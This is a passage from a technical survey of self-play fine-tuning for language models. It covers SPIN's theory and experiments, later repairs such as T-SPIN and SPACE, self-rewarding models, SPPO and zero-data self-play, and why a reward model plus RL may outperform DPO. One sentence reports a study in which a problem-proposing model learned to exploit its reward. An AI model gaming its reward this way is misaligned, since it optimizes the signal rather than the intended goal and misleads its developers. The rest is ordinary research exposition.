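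Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, which make up 80% and 20% of the demonstrations, and the model starts by giving each a probability of 50%. The ratios of the data's probabilities to the model's are 1.6 and 0.4. If λ is 1, the model multiplies its probabilities by these ratios and matches the data after one round, at 80% and 20%. If λ is 2, it multiplies by their square roots, 1.26 and 0.63, and after rescaling the first answer gets 67%. If λ is 0.5, it multiplies by their squares, 2.56 and 0.16, and after rescaling the first answer overshoots to 94%. The next round overshoots in the other direction and returns it to 50%.

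| λ | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 57% | 62% |
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 74% |
| 1 | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 94% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 50% | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

In the table, each round multiplies the difference between the model's log-odds for two answers and the data's log-odds by 1 − 1/λ. When λ is 2, the factor is 0.5, so the difference halves every round. When λ is 0.5, the factor is −1, so the model swings back and forth forever, even though π_data is a fixed point, as Theorem 5.2 requires. For any smaller λ, the swings grow.

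In their experiments, Chen and colleagues set λ to 0.1 in every round but the last, where they raised it to 5. With λ at 0.1 the factor is −9, so exact training would make the model swing from one extreme to the other. But their scores rose steadily, presumably because each round stopped well short of the minimum. A round consisted of two passes over the data at a very low learning rate, with one demonstration and one or two sampled answers per prompt. The theorem is therefore a poor guide to how much the model changed in a round, but it does explain why they raised λ at the end. A larger λ makes corrections smaller and more stable as the model gets close to the data.

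### How the same target can produce a different model

The theorems cast some doubt on the claim that SFT leaves information unused, because SFT also has its minimum at π_data. With unlimited demonstrations and a perfect fit, SFT would produce the same model as SPIN, so any advantage of SPIN has to come from how the two methods treat a model that does not match π_data.

SFT minimizes KL(π_data ‖ π), which averages over the demonstrations. *Inverse-RLignment* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2024) contrasts this with the reverse divergence, KL(π ‖ π_data), which averages over the model's own answers. Suppose 90% of the model's answers match the demonstrations, and the other 10% are invented answers of a kind found in only one in a million demonstrations. The first divergence is only about 0.1, because the model still gives every good answer nine-tenths of the probability it should have. The second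 is about 1.1, because the invented answers are very improbable under the data. The reverse divergence therefore penalizes invented answers much more heavily.

The reverse divergence also penalizes a model less for losing variety. If the model dropped half of the good answers but produced nothing outside the data, the reverse divergence would be 0.69, while the SFT divergence would be infinite. Researchers call SFT mass-covering, because it spreads probability over everything in the data, and training on the reverse divergence mode-seeking, because it may settle on a part of the data.

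SPIN is closely related to the reverse KL divergence. If we put the ideal main player, log(π_data/π_t), into the opponent's objective and set λ to 1, the terms in π_t cancel and the objective becomes −KL(π ‖ π_data), which makes the opponent's step exactly mode-seeking. Real training only approximates this, but unlike SFT, it uses the model's own answers.

A second argument is that errors build up. SFT trains the model to continue the demonstrator's text, but in use the model continues its own, and an early mistake can lead it into situations that no demonstration covers. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, cite a classic analysis of imitation in which the upper bound on how far the model falls short of the demonstrator grows with the square of the task's length. They also cite a more recent result that SFT need not get worse on longer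 tasks, as long as training finds the exact minimum of the loss. Nobody can guarantee that for a large neural network, so it remains unclear how much this argument counts against SFT in practice.

Li, Li and colleagues (2024) provide the best evidence that demonstrations contain something extra, in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*. They started from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from someone's behaviour the reward they seem to be pursuing. A demonstration carries an implicit preference, they argue, because its writer chose it over everything else they could have written. They looked for the reward whose optimal policy makes the demonstrations most probable, and found that following the gradient raises the log-probability of a demonstration and lowers that of an answer sampled from the current model. SPIN is a special case of their method in which the model writes new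 answers only once per training run.

Li and colleagues trained models on only the chosen answers from Anthropic's dialogue dataset. On test dialogues, the SFT model gave a higher probability to the rejected answers than to the chosen ones, while models trained with their own two methods did the opposite. The SFT result doesn't show that the model would write worse answers, because the probability of a whole answer also depends on its length. But they tested all the methods on the same pairs, and the difference in results suggests that a model can learn some of what people prefer from contrast with its own outputs, without any preference labels.

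### Games and generative adversarial networks

The name "self-play" comes from programs that learn games by playing against themselves. Arthur Samuel's checkers program did this in the 1950s, TD-Gammon learned backgammon this way in the 1990s, and AlphaGo Zero later learned Go this way and defeated the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. In each case, the opponent gets stronger as the learner does, so the learner always has a suitable challenge. SPIN's task likewise gets harder as the model improves, because its later answers are harder to tell from the demonstrations than its first ones.

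The analogy fails because Go and SPIN decide the winner differently. The rules of Go determine who won, so a program can discover moves that no person has played and learn that they are good. SPIN always treats the demonstration as the winner, so the model can get better at resembling the demonstrations but cannot find out that it has surpassed them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed set of demonstrations limits how good the model can get.

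SPIN is more closely related to the generative adversarial network (GAN), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. In a GAN, a generator produces imitations of real data and a discriminator learns to tell them from the real data. In SPIN, the newer version of a language model acts as the discriminator and the older version of the same model acts as the generator.

Besides saving memory, this avoids the need for reinforcement learning. In a GAN for images, the discriminator's gradient can pass through the image to the generator. It can't pass through text because tokens are discrete, so an adversarial method for language normally treats the discriminator's score as a reward and uses reinforcement learning. Like DPO, SPIN avoids this because the opponent's best response has a known formula.

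Later researchers have gone back to using a separate discriminator, despite the extra training it requires. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) uses one to train a student model on the answers of a teacher whose internal probabilities are unavailable. The discriminator learns with a Bradley-Terry loss to score the teacher's answers above the student's, and GRPO trains the student to produce answers that score higher. The paper explicitly presents as distillation what SPIN also did on UltraChat, where the demonstrations came from OpenAI's models. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that such a score favours whatever distinguishes the teacher from the student, so it does not directly measure quality.

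*Right in the Right Way* (2026) deals with that problem by combining a discriminator with a verifier, a program that checks whether an answer is correct. The discriminator's score counts only for answers that pass the check, so the model learns to write like a person without giving up accuracy. The discriminator trains alone for the first 20 steps, then on a mixture of recent and older answers so that it doesn't forget earlier tricks. It also stops learning whenever it becomes too accurate, because it could otherwise overpower the model. SPIN needs none of this, but it has its own stability problems.

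### The original experiments

Chen and colleagues started from zephyr-7b-sft-full, a version of Mistral-7B already trained with SFT on 200,000 UltraChat dialogues. They took 50,000 prompts from the same dialogues and ran four rounds. From the second round on, they also kept the previous round's answers, which doubled the training set to 100,000 pairs. They reported that the whole process took about 36 hours on eight A100 processors, including less than six hours generating answers.

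They measured progress mainly with the Open LLM Leaderboard, which averages scores on six tests. Five are multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense, and the sixth, GSM8K, tests mathematics. They also used MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 gives answers to open-ended questions a score out of ten.

| Model | Leaderboard average | Change from previous round | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 58.14 | | 5.94 |
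| SPIN, round 1 | 60.80 | +2.66 | 6.46 |
| SPIN, round 2 | 62.12 | +1.32 | 6.65 |
| SPIN, round 3 | 62.97 | +0.85 | 6.78 |
| SPIN, round 4 | 63.16 | +0.19 | Not reported |

Two tests, GSM8K and TruthfulQA, accounted for more than three-quarters of the gain on the leaderboard. GSM8K rose from 26.8% to 39.0%, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, rose from 43.7% to 54.9%. The score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by about a point. Individual answers didn't always become more careful. Asked about the economy of the town of Horsham, the model after round 3 opened with the usual disclaimer and then quoted a growth forecast of 2.3% a year from a supposed 2019 report, although the demonstration gave no figures.

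Chen and colleagues took the shrinking gains as a sign that the model was approaching its limit, but their training settings could also explain them. They cut the learning rate to a fifth of its original value for the last two rounds and also raised λ fifty-fold for the last one, so smaller changes were likely anyway. They did show that starting a new round helps more than extending the current one. Most of the first round's improvement came in its first two passes over the data, and extra passes never brought the model up to the level of round 2.

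A DPO model trained from the same starting point on about 62,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4 scored 61.31 on the leaderboard. SPIN overtook it in the second round without using any preference labels. DPO training after the fourth round of SPIN raised the score further, to 64.05, which suggests that the preference pairs still helped. But multiple-choice tests are a poor measure of the quality of open-ended answers, which preference pairs are meant to improve. On MT-Bench, Shen and colleagues give the published score of the DPO-trained Zephyr model as 7.34, well above SPIN's 6.78.

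The claim that more SFT could not improve the model further is based on two tests. One more epoch (a full pass over the data) of SFT lowered the leaderboard average from 58.14 to 57.23. In a separate run that started from Mistral-7B, the second and third epochs added less than one point to the score reached after the first.

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, started from the same model but got a different result. The model scored 38.56 on their own set of ten tests before further training. SPIN on 50,000 prompts peaked at 41.14 in the third round, while SFT on the same 50,000 reached 40.65 and two more epochs of SFT on all 200,000 demonstrations reached 42.01. The two studies' results differ most on GSM8K, where extra SFT lowered the score by about a point in the first study but raised it from 25.9% to 42.3% in the second. Such a large difference probably comes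 from training settings or prompt format, and it makes the first study's SFT baseline look weak.

Other reruns also found smaller benefits. Li and colleagues gained about 1.5 points on their version of the leaderboard in two rounds with the same Zephyr model, compared with 4 points in the original. With Pythia-1.4B, the average barely changed, from 37.27 to 37.35 and then to 37.18.

Shen and colleagues tried SPIN as a replacement for SFT. They started from the untuned Mistral-7B and ran one round, with a single pass over 50,000 demonstrations. The model scored 7.04 on MT-Bench, more than Chen and colleagues' original SPIN model had reached in three rounds. Shen and colleagues' SFT model scored 6.77, almost the same as the 6.78 that Chen and colleagues had reported for SPIN. Scores from different laboratories are not strictly comparable, but much of the original gain on MT-Bench may have come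 from starting with an unusually weak SFT model. SPIN beat Shen and colleagues' stronger SFT model by 0.27 points, and they treat a difference of 0.11 on this benchmark as noise.

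## Why self-play fine-tuning stalls, and the proposed repairs

SPIN's gains shrink from round to round, and in some reruns its scores fell after the third round. Researchers have raised three relevant objections: the demonstrations limit how good the model can get, the loss gives less guidance as the model's answers become more like the demonstrations, and a simplified version of SPIN makes the same updates as SFT on average.

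### The demonstrations as a ceiling

Chen and colleagues suggest using a target that changes during training to get past the limit the demonstrations impose, but they leave this to future work. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, add that SPIN needs a demonstration for every prompt, so a developer can't extend training just by collecting more prompts.

Most models that need fine-tuning are still well below this ceiling. The demonstrations in the original SPIN experiments came from a stronger model, so the ceiling probably doesn't explain why a 7-billion-parameter model levelled off after four rounds. It matters more once a model writes answers about as good as the demonstrations. To improve the model beyond that point, the developer needs a way to recognize answers better than the demonstrations, which means bringing back a judge.

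Yuan and colleagues used the model to judge its own answers. They first trained Llama 2 70B by SFT on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to evaluate an answer. In each later round, the model wrote four answers to every new prompt and scored each one out of five, with a point each for qualities such as relevance and clarity. It scored every answer three times, and the scores were averaged. They then trained the model with DPO, using the highest-scoring answer to each prompt as the chosen one and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one. The resulting model wrote and judged the answers in the next round.

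They measured the results with AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's on 805 prompts. They also checked how often the model ranked two answers the same way people had.

| Model | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Agreement with human rankings | Answer length relative to first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 9.94% | 78.7% | 1.0 |
| After one round of self-rewarding | 15.38% | 80.4% | 1.4 |
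| After two rounds | 20.44% | 81.7% | 2.3 |

The model became better at judging responses as well as writing them, although the later rounds added no examples of judging. But most of the improvement in judging came from training on the evaluation examples, which Yuan and colleagues had selected for agreement with human rankings. Before this training, the model's judgments matched people's 65.1% of the time. The examples added 13.6 points, and self-rewarding added 3.

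The longer answers also make the win rates hard to interpret, because language models used as judges tend to favour length. But when Yuan and colleagues compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written them, the later models still did better. Mathematics and reasoning improved little, and accuracy on GSM8K fell from 60.3% to 57.7% over the two rounds. The researchers concluded that the method mainly helps a model use what it already knows.

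A simplified version of the method in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) shows why. The reward for an answer is the log-probability the model itself gives it. If we put this reward into the formula for the optimal RLHF policy, with the current model as the reference policy and β set to 1, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. If a model gives two answers probabilities of 60% and 40%, they become 69% and 31% after one round. This helps if the favoured answer is right, but otherwise it makes a mistake more likely.

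Others have tried to improve the judge. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes meta-rewarding, in which the model also evaluates its own judgments and trains on the better ones. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) has the model judge individual steps of a mathematical solution instead of the whole answer.

### A separate judge and a game between answers

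Self-play preference optimization (SPPO) uses a separate model to judge answers. In *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) had the model being trained write several answers to each of 60,000 prompts, which came without any answers of their own. PairRM, a preference model with only 0.4 billion parameters, then estimated how often each answer would beat the others.

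SPPO also drops the Bradley-Terry model. People's preferences can run in a circle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of scores can represent this. Wu and colleagues look for a policy whose answers win at least half the time, on average, against those of any other policy. Two copies of this policy playing each other are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing strategy. If A always beats B, B always beats C and C always beats A, the equilibrium policy chooses each a third of the time.

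To approach the equilibrium, each round minimizes the squared difference between

log( π(y|x) / π_t(y|x) ) and η × ( win rate of y against π_t − ½ )

where η sets the size of the step. With η at 1, an answer that wins 80% of the time should become e^0.3, or about 1.35, times as probable, and one that wins half the time should stay where it is. SPIN and DPO constrain only the gap between two answers, but here every answer has its own target.

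After training with SPPO, Mistral-7B-Instruct won 28.53% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo on a version of AlpacaEval 2 that corrects for length, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct won 38.77%, both gains of more than 11 points. Repeated DPO with the same judge tended to lower scores on other benchmarks, but SPPO did not. Wu and colleagues stress that they used no answers or labels from a stronger language model, but they did rely on PairRM, so SPPO is limited by the judge instead of by the demonstrations. *S-SPPO* (2026) argues that PairRM's margins are poorly calibrated, and adjusts them according to how similar the two answers are in meaning.

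### Self-play with no starting data

More recent methods need neither prompts nor demonstrations. One copy of a model, the proposer, writes problems, and another, the solver, tries to answer them. These methods usually use reinforcement learning, so they are not supervised alternatives to RLHF, but they show what has to replace the demonstrations.

In *Absolute Zero* (2025), a single model both sets and solves programming tasks. It might write a short Python function and an input, then try to predict the output. Running the code gives the correct answer, so nobody has to supply it. Other systems use different sources of outside information. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains search agents on questions they write themselves, with access to a search engine. *Tempo-Zero* (2026) asks questions about videos generated by programs and checks the answers against a record of what each program did. *Self-Play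 Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) applies self-play to pretraining, with computer programs as the source of text. The model's loss on natural data fell predictably as computation increased, although it had never trained on such data.

Without such a check, the training signal has to come from the model itself. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) points out that there is no reason to trust the proposer's solution over the solver's when both are the same network. For some kinds of problem, its method rewards the solver for agreeing with the majority of its own attempts. On two test sets, a 3-billion-parameter model trained by self-play reached 94.8% and 60.0%. A control rewarded only for correct formatting reached 82.6% and 55.3%, so the model learned more than the format. But a majority vote also rewards mistakes the model makes consistently.

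Many of these systems stall as SPIN does. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) trained two mathematics models on answers the models had labelled themselves. By the third round, the smaller model's score had risen from 37.1 to 40.3 and the larger model's from 45.3 to 50.6. Further rounds added little or lowered the scores. In *MM-Zero* (2026), however, an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model was still improving in the fifth round.

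How problems are chosen may matter as much as how answers are checked. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) found that removing the filter on proposed problems made training collapse irreversibly, whatever the reward. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) cites a study that traced the plateau in long runs to a proposer that had learned to exploit its reward. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) argues that a system needs to keep seeking outside information suited to its current ability. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) takes a small step in that direction by showing the proposer a few human-written examples.

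Most of this progress is in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. There are exceptions. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025), for example, reports that a 3-billion-parameter Llama model improved at following instructions without new data. For open-ended answers, the judge is the weak point. Yu and colleagues tested nine language models and reward models on 150 pairs designed to mislead a judge by length, formatting or tone. Average accuracy ranged from 36% to 54% (guessing would give 50%). With a written list of criteria, it rose to between 64% and 84%.

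### When the model's answers resemble the demonstrations

The second objection applies even if the demonstrations are far better than anything the model can write. SPIN's loss depends on the difference between the log-ratios of the demonstration y and the model's own answer y′. If the two answers are identical, the difference is zero and the loss is 0.693 for every policy, so every policy is optimal for that pair. Wang and colleagues argue that this makes SPIN unstable as the model improves.

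The argument is right about identical answers, but a model can match the distribution of the demonstrations without reproducing each one. Suppose the demonstrations and the model both give answers A and B half the time. Half the pairs contain identical answers and have no effect. In the other half, A is the demonstration as often as B is, and any change that lowers the loss on one kind of pair raises it by more on the other. The current policy is therefore still the best one, as SPIN's first theorem requires. In practice, however, each prompt has only one demonstration and one or two samples, so once the model's distribution is close to that of the demonstrations, the optimizer may mostly be fitting sampling noise.

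Two repairs came from the same group at Nanjing University and Alibaba. The table gives average scores from separate experiments, each with its own set of ten tests, so scores are comparable only within an experiment.

| | SPIN, from Zephyr-7B | Triplet-based SPIN, from Zephyr-7B | SPIN, from Mistral-7B | SPACE, from Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 38.56 | 38.56 | 48.42 | 48.42 |
| Round 1 | 40.07 | 39.75 | 48.51 | 50.18 |
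| Round 2 | 39.84 | 42.56 | 47.82 | 51.48 |
| Round 3 | 41.14 | 42.79 | 49.33 | 51.83 |
| Round 4 | 40.92 | 43.23 | 48.61 | 52.03 |
| Round 5 | 40.62 | 43.47 | 48.57 | 52.43 |

SPIN's score falls by less than a point after round 3 in both experiments, which is no more than it usually varies between rounds. The results are therefore stronger evidence that SPIN fails to improve steadily than that it collapses.

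### Triplet-based SPIN

Triplet-based SPIN (T-SPIN) adds a third answer, y₀, which the original model wrote before any self-play. The loss for a prompt is

−log σ( α log π(y) − α log π(y′) ) − w log σ( α log π(y′) − α log π(y₀) )

The first term trains the model to prefer the demonstration to its latest answer, and the second trains it to prefer its latest answer to its original one. If y and y′ are the same, the first term is constant, but the second still depends on the policy. Wang and colleagues set α to 1 and w to 0.1, except in the first round, where w is 0 because y′ and y₀ come from the same model.

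The loss also omits the reference policy, which is meant to correct a second problem. SPIN rewards an answer for becoming more probable than it was under the previous model, but text generation depends only on its current probability. In the second round of SPIN, the demonstration had a higher reward but a lower probability than the model's own answer in nearly half the training examples. To remove the reference policy, Wang and colleagues replaced the KL penalty in the opponent's objective with a bonus for entropy, which measures how varied the answers are. The opponent's best policy is then proportional to exp(score/α), so the score can simply be α log π.

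This mismatch may not be a fault. If a model matched the demonstrations perfectly, a demonstration would be less probable than the model's own answer about half the time, because both would come from the same distribution. Removing the reference policy also removes SPIN's guarantee that a perfect match is a stopping point. At a perfect match, every gap in T-SPIN's first term is as likely as the same gap with the opposite sign, so that term is smallest when the model makes all the answers equally probable, even those that are rare among the demonstrations. Wang and colleagues prove formulas for the opponent's best policy and the gradient, but neither result shows that training leads the model to match the demonstrations.

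T-SPIN nevertheless did well in their experiments. With 50,000 demonstrations, it scored 42.56 after two rounds, slightly more than SFT did with all 200,000, and kept improving. Almost 90% of the total gain came from two of the ten tests. GSM8K rose from 25.9% to 40.7%, and IFEval, which checks whether answers obey instructions such as a word limit, rose from 2.8% to 31.1%.

In an experiment without the second term, the average reached 41.63 in the third round and 41.79 in the fifth, compared with 43.47 for the full method and 40.62 for SPIN, so both changes seem to have helped. The average dipped from 39.75 to 39.45 in the second round before recovering, and GSM8K scores fluctuated between 29.9% and 41.7%. With the term, GSM8K scores stayed close to 40.7% from the second round on, so it seems to make training steadier as well as more effective.

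### SPACE

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SPACE*, kept the reference policy and stopped comparing the two answers with each other. Their method uses noise contrastive estimation, a technique for learning a distribution by training a classifier to tell real samples from artificial ones whose distribution is known. Here the artificial samples are the previous model's answers. If r(y) is log( π(y|x) / π_t(y|x) ) and the model writes one answer per demonstration, the loss is

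−log σ( r(y) ) − log σ( −r(y′) )

The first term raises the probability of the demonstration and the second lowers that of the model's answer, each relative to the previous model. If the two answers are identical, the terms pull in opposite directions and balance at r = 0, where the loss is 1.39. At r = 1 it is 1.63. SPACE thus tells the model to leave the answer's probability alone, while SPIN's loss would be 0.69 in both cases. With μ generated answers per demonstration, the general loss is

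−log( 1 / (1 + μe^(−r(y))) ) − μ log( 1 / (1 + e^(r(y′))/μ) )

SPACE guarantees that the policy that minimizes its loss matches the distribution of the demonstrations, and that a model that already matches it will still do so after the next round. Both guarantees assume that training finds the exact minimum, with enough data and a model that can represent that distribution. Under the same assumptions, SPIN also matches the distribution in one round if λ is 1, and SFT does so without any generated answers. The guarantees therefore don't explain why SPACE should do better in practice.

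Mistral-7B gained 4.0 points over five rounds of SPACE, but never gained a full point with SPIN or self-play versions of IPO and SimPO. Its GSM8K score with SPACE rose from 37.7% to 46.0%. SPACE with 50,000 demonstrations also beat SFT on 200,000, even when SFT went through the data twice.

Much of SPACE's advantage over SPIN may come from making good answers more probable, as SFT does, rather than from the mechanism that motivated the method. SPACE already led by 1.7 points after the first round, when the model's answers should have been easy to tell apart from the demonstrations because the base model that wrote them had not yet trained on those demonstrations. In that round, the reward of the demonstrations rose under SPACE but fell under SPIN, which widened the gap between the two rewards by making the reward of the model's own answers fall faster.

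Each round took about four hours on eight H100 processors, including 50 minutes to generate answers. Generating three answers per demonstration raised the first-round score from 50.18 to 51.25 but more than doubled the training time, and the advantage had disappeared by the third round.

### The linear version of SPIN is SFT

The third objection is that the model's own answers may not contribute anything. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove this for a variant of SPIN with two changes. It replaces the logistic loss with a linear one, and it samples y′ from the current policy at every step instead of from a frozen opponent. The loss for a pair, leaving out the reference policy because it doesn't affect the gradient, is

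−log π(y|x) + log π(y′|x)

The first term is the SFT loss. The second contributes the average of ∇ log π(y′|x) over the policy's own answers, and this average is always zero:

Σ π(y′|x) ∇ log π(y′|x) = Σ ∇π(y′|x) = ∇1 = 0

The probabilities add up to 1 whatever the weights are, so their sum cannot change. Viewed as reinforcement learning, the second term is a policy gradient in which every answer gets the same reward, so there is no reason to change the policy. The proof makes no assumption about the kind of model.

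Individual samples still move the policy. Suppose it gives answers A and B 80% and 20% of the time, and a single weight sets the log-odds between them. Raising this weight changes log π(A) at a rate of 0.2 and log π(B) at a rate of −0.8. The average over samples is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0, but any one sample gives 0.2 or −0.8. In the linear version, sampling therefore takes time and adds noise, while the average update is the same as in SFT.

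Real SPIN starts each round the same way. Before the first step, the policy matches the frozen opponent and all pairs have equal weight. The gradient terms from the model's own answers therefore average to zero again, leaving the SFT gradient multiplied by λ/2. After that, both differences from the linear version begin to matter.

As in DPO, the logistic loss gives less weight to pairs that the model already separates well, so the gradients from its own answers no longer have to cancel. The frozen opponent has a separate effect, because its answers no longer represent the current policy. With a linear loss, this would be disastrous. If the demonstrations are 80% A and 20% B and the opponent gives each 50%, the average loss is

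−0.3 log π(A) + 0.3 log π(B)

which falls without limit as the probability of B approaches zero, though B makes up a fifth of the demonstrations. This is the runaway behaviour that led Chen and colleagues to reject the linear loss. Drawing new samples at every step would prevent it on average, because B would appear less often among the rejected answers as its probability fell.

The theorem rules out the simple explanation that a model learns more from demonstrations merely by seeing its own answers next to them. It doesn't show that SPIN as published is equivalent to SFT, but any systematic advantage over SFT has to come from the logistic weights, the frozen opponent or training stopping short of the exact minimum. The original experiments did not test these separately.

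## The case for keeping a reward model and reinforcement learning

The theorem about linear SPIN comes from a wider study of why reinforcement learning helps. Swamy and colleagues point out that the most capable models usually go through both stages of RLHF. In the comparisons they cite, training on fresh answers scored by a reward model beats training directly on the preference pairs. This is puzzling, because neither stage adds information about what people want. The reward model learns people's preferences only from the pairs, so by information theory's data processing inequality, it can't hold more information about those preferences than the pairs do. The policy's new answers add none either, because the reward model labels them, not a person. DPO uses the pairs directly, so one would expect it to do at least as well.

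Two common arguments for reinforcement learning don't explain why it would help language models. The first is that a robot can learn to recover from its mistakes by practising a task, but a language model can't delete a token it has already written. The second is that a goal is often simpler to state than the behaviour that achieves it, but developers often build the reward model from a network as large as the policy, so what it learns could be just as complicated as the behaviour.

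### Conditions under which the second stage changes nothing

Swamy and colleagues first proved that the puzzle is real. They distinguish global from local reward models. A global reward model, the kind used in RLHF, assigns one number to a whole answer. A local reward model is a policy used to score answers, and the score is the sum of the log-probabilities it assigns to the answer's tokens.

By their first equivalence theorem, RLHF and direct training on the pairs produce the same policy if three assumptions hold. The global and local models must be able to express exactly the same set of scoring functions, training must always find the exact optimum, and there must be no reference policy, so an entropy bonus replaces the KL penalty.

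Both methods begin by minimizing the same classification loss on the same pairs, over the same set of scoring functions, so they arrive at the same function. The reward model's score for an answer is therefore log π̂, where π̂ is the policy that direct training finds. The reinforcement learning stage then looks for the policy that maximizes expected score plus entropy, which gives each answer a probability proportional to the exponential of its score. Since the score is log π̂, that policy is π̂. For example, if direct training gives two answers probabilities of 70% and 30%, the reward model scores them at −0.36 and −1.20, and exponentiating those scores gives back 70% and 30%.

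A second theorem restores the reference policy and shows that RLHF and DPO have the same solution. It also assumes that the language model can represent both the policy that minimizes the DPO loss among all possible policies and that policy's counterpart without a reference policy. Neither theorem requires much data or pairs that cover the range of possible answers, so scarce or narrow data would harm both methods equally.

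### An experiment with a single optimizer

Most comparisons of DPO with RLHF change the optimizer as well as the data, because RLHF uses PPO. Swamy and colleagues kept the optimizer the same by using the DPO loss throughout. They trained Pythia models of 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. After SFT, the offline version trained for one pass over about 93,000 human preference pairs. The global reward model started from the same SFT model and trained on the same pairs.

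For the online version, the policy generated 25 summaries of each post, and the reward model ranked them. DPO then trained on the top-ranked and bottom-ranked summaries, with the same settings and number of steps as in the offline version. The policy generated all the summaries before this training began, so "online" here means one large batch of new summaries rather than continual sampling.

GPT-4o judged the results on 600 posts. Online DPO's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher than offline DPO's, and this gap stayed about the same as the preference data was cut to smaller fractions. A round of online DPO also improved a policy that had already been through offline DPO, and improved it more than a second pass over the human pairs did. The reward model had trained only on those pairs, so it had apparently learned something from them that DPO had not. The improvement also appeared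 on a measure that needs no judge, which combines the likelihood of the preference data with the KL divergence from the reference policy.

Theory predicts no gap, but one appeared in the experiment, so at least one of the theorem's assumptions must fail in practice. Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations.

### Explanations they tested and doubted

One explanation is that offline methods are bad at keeping the policy near the reference policy. A loss on fixed pairs restrains the policy only on the answers in those pairs, and other researchers have proved that DPO needs preference data with wider coverage than RLHF does. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes, but they note that adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO doesn't close the whole gap, that SimPO does well without a reference policy, and that both versions in their experiment used the same regularizer.

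Fresh samples might also make it easier to find a good policy, even if they contain no new information. Filling in more squares makes a Sudoku puzzle easier, although the original squares already determine the solution. If this were the reason, more samples should help more. The researchers nearly tripled the online training set by adding posts from the SFT data, and the win rate barely rose. This is fairly weak evidence against the explanation, because the first batch of samples may already have supplied most of the benefit.

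A third possibility is that reward models can learn from a wider range of data. A model can learn to judge routes through a maze from comparisons of successful routes with all sorts of failures, but to find its own way it must learn which direction is best at every junction. Many reward models, including the one in this experiment, are trained on comparisons between answers from many sources. Swamy and colleagues therefore built a narrower dataset, in which the SFT policy wrote both summaries in every pair and GPT-4o chose the winner. A round of online DPO still improved the policy that offline DPO had produced.

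In the same experiment, online DPO only matched offline DPO when it started from the SFT policy, a result that deserves more attention than the paper gives it. Online DPO's advantage in the main experiment disappeared once the offline pairs also came from the policy's own answers. Much of that advantage may therefore have come from the fresh answers rather than the reward model.

Fresh answers from the policy could plausibly help even when their labels come from a reward model trained on older ones, though Swamy and colleagues doubt that fresh answers have any value in themselves, on the grounds that nobody has explained how they would help. The DPO loss doesn't determine what happens to answers outside its training pairs, and those can include most of what the policy writes. Labeling the policy's own answers constrains their probabilities, even if the labels only reflect what the reward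 model learned from older comparisons.

The remaining explanation is that reward models are better than policies at judging unfamiliar answers, but the researchers found that the difference already exists for familiar ones. On held-out pairs from the same dataset, the global reward model predicted people's choices best, the local one did worse, and DPO's implicit reward did worst. The ranking was the same when each was used to pick the best of many sampled summaries. This helps explain why online training works, but not why the same network learns less from the same data when it has to represent the reward as a policy.

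### The generation-verification gap

Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that judging a summary is easier to learn than writing a good one, an example of a generation-verification gap. Many problems in computer science are similarly easier to check than to solve. Checking a completed Sudoku takes a minute, while solving one can take an hour. If P does not equal NP, as is widely believed, the difference grows enormously with size for some problems.

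Summarization seems to have such a gap. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of the policy's summaries almost as well as one of equal size, and a much larger one did no better. A fairly simple function therefore seems enough to judge these summaries.

This alone doesn't explain the experiment, because the reward model and the policy were the same size and could represent equally complicated functions. The second part of the hypothesis is that neural networks tend to learn simple functions first and need fewer examples to learn them. The reward model therefore learns a simple scoring rule. Reinforcement learning then finds the best policy for that rule, so the whole procedure considers only policies that are optimal for some simple reward. DPO searches among all policies, including the many that fit the same preference pairs but correspond to no simple rule. Swamy and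 colleagues accordingly state in the abstract of the published version (2026) that two-stage training needs less data.

According to a third theorem, DPO-style training would find the same policy as RLHF if it were restricted to policies that are optimal for simple rewards. The theorem assumes that the language model can represent the optimal policy exactly and that the resulting implicit reward is itself simple. But nobody knows a practical way to impose that restriction, other than training a reward model and then optimizing against it.

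It may seem odd that a policy can be more complicated than the reward it maximizes, since DPO's derivation converts each into the other. The reason is that a policy has to choose tokens before it knows how the answer will end. Suppose that a summary earns 2 points for a good ending and 0 for a bad one, whatever its first word. After the first word A, the reference policy writes a good ending 10% of the time, and after B, 50% of the time. With β at 1, the values of the two first words to the optimal policy are

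A: log(0.1 × e² + 0.9) = 0.49

B: log(0.5 × e² + 0.5) = 1.43

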